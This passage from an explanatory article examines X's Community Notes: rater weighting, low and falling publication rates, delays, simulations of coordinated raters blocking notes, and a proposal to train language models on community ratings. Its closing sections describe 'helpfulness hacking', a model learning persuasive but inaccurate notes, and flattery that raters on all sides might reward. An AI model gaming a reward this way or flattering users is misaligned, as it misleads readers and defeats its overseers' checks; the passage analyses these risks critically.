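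The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and opened the programme to the public in November 2022. The link between viewpoint and ratings would also have weakened if people had become fairer. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of controversial and other notes do not identify the mechanism.

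They propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are. For each person, the method calculates σᵤ², the average squared gap between that person's ratings and the model's predictions, and gives their ratings a weight of 1/σᵤ². Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority is easy to predict once the model knows their viewpoint, so they keep their influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

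But a predictable rater isn't necessarily an honest one. Someone who votes strictly for their own side may be easier to predict than someone who reads each note carefully. If the typical errors in predicting their ratings are 0.1 and 0.4, the partisan gets 16 times the weight. A program that votes by a fixed rule could get even more. The test also measures how well the method predicts ratings, not whether it selects more accurate notes.

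### How many notes get through?

X publishes few notes because it requires agreement between opponents. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared when their status changed. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a verdict of any kind on 11.5% of notes. Truong and colleagues cite a publication rate of about 6% for Meta.

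The share has been falling on X since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Truong and colleagues report that it peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and was 8.2% in May 2025. Many of the rejected notes deserve rejection, but one study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it to users.

Delay also reduces the benefit. Published notes took 26 hours on average to appear. According to research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues, a note attached within 12 hours roughly halves a post's reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%.

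### Can a small group block a note?

A rule that lets each side block the other's notes also lets saboteurs block them. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When each person rated a small share of the notes, which is more realistic, it typically left over 40% unpublished. The figure exceeded 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others.

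The researchers then added bad raters who marked down helpful notes with a particular slant. When bad raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could block most of the targeted notes.

The helpfulness score was meant to catch such people. In a related test with bad raters who marked down any helpful note, the score worked well until they made up about 12% of all raters. By then, the bad raters had changed the outcomes so much that their ratings matched those outcomes.

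Five per cent of all raters would be tens of thousands of people, but a campaign against one note presumably needs only a similar share of the people who rate that note. Notes in the simulation received 92 ratings on average, and 20% of that is about 18.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note, which had been rated helpful, lost that status after about a day. Journalism researchers found at least 20 other appeals by this channel and another. The campaign may well have worked, but one case cannot prove it, because three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway.

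Very active raters can have a large effect without any campaign. Nudo and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their helpful status. They do not compare this with removing the same number of ratings at random, so some of those notes may have been close to the threshold. Removing the top 10,000 raters had a larger effect. The paper describes this group as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving the most active raters less weight.

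### Training a model to win over both sides

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, combine the predictions into an estimate of iₙ, and use that estimate as the reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X publishes.

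Predicting the ratings would remove the need for several users to judge the same answer. But iₙ alone is not enough to reward agreement. With the same invented viewpoints, suppose one side would give draft A an average rating of 1 and the other 0.4, while both would give draft B 0.65. Draft A has an iₙ of 0.5 and draft B has 0.45, so training on iₙ alone would favour the more divisive draft. Community Notes would reject draft A because its slant of 0.6 is over the limit. A developer would need to include a similar limit in the reward.

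Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also expect a model trained only to maximize the score to settle into a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest rewarding some novelty as well. AI writers could also produce more notes than people can rate. X now lets AI contributors write notes but not rate them, and Indicator, which covers the programme, reports that there is already a significant backlog.

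*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes by how helpful raters found them, using iₙ, and by how quickly they reached a verdict. These are sensible measures of whether people accept AI-written notes, but they could not reveal helpfulness hacking, because a model trained to raise iₙ would score well whether or not its notes were true. Detecting it would require a separate check of the facts.

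X can leave a disputed post without a note, but a chatbot trained this way would have to give some reply to a disputed question. It could describe both views, which people on each side might accept, but that would be a poor answer if one view were false.

Agreement between opponents also cannot correct a mistake that both sides make. If people of every political view prefer flattery, as they may have done with GPT-4o, a flattering answer will have a high iₙ and no slant. The algorithm also models only one divide, so if speakers of a minority dialect are spread evenly across the political spectrum, it has no term for what they share and will treat their objections to a note as random errors.
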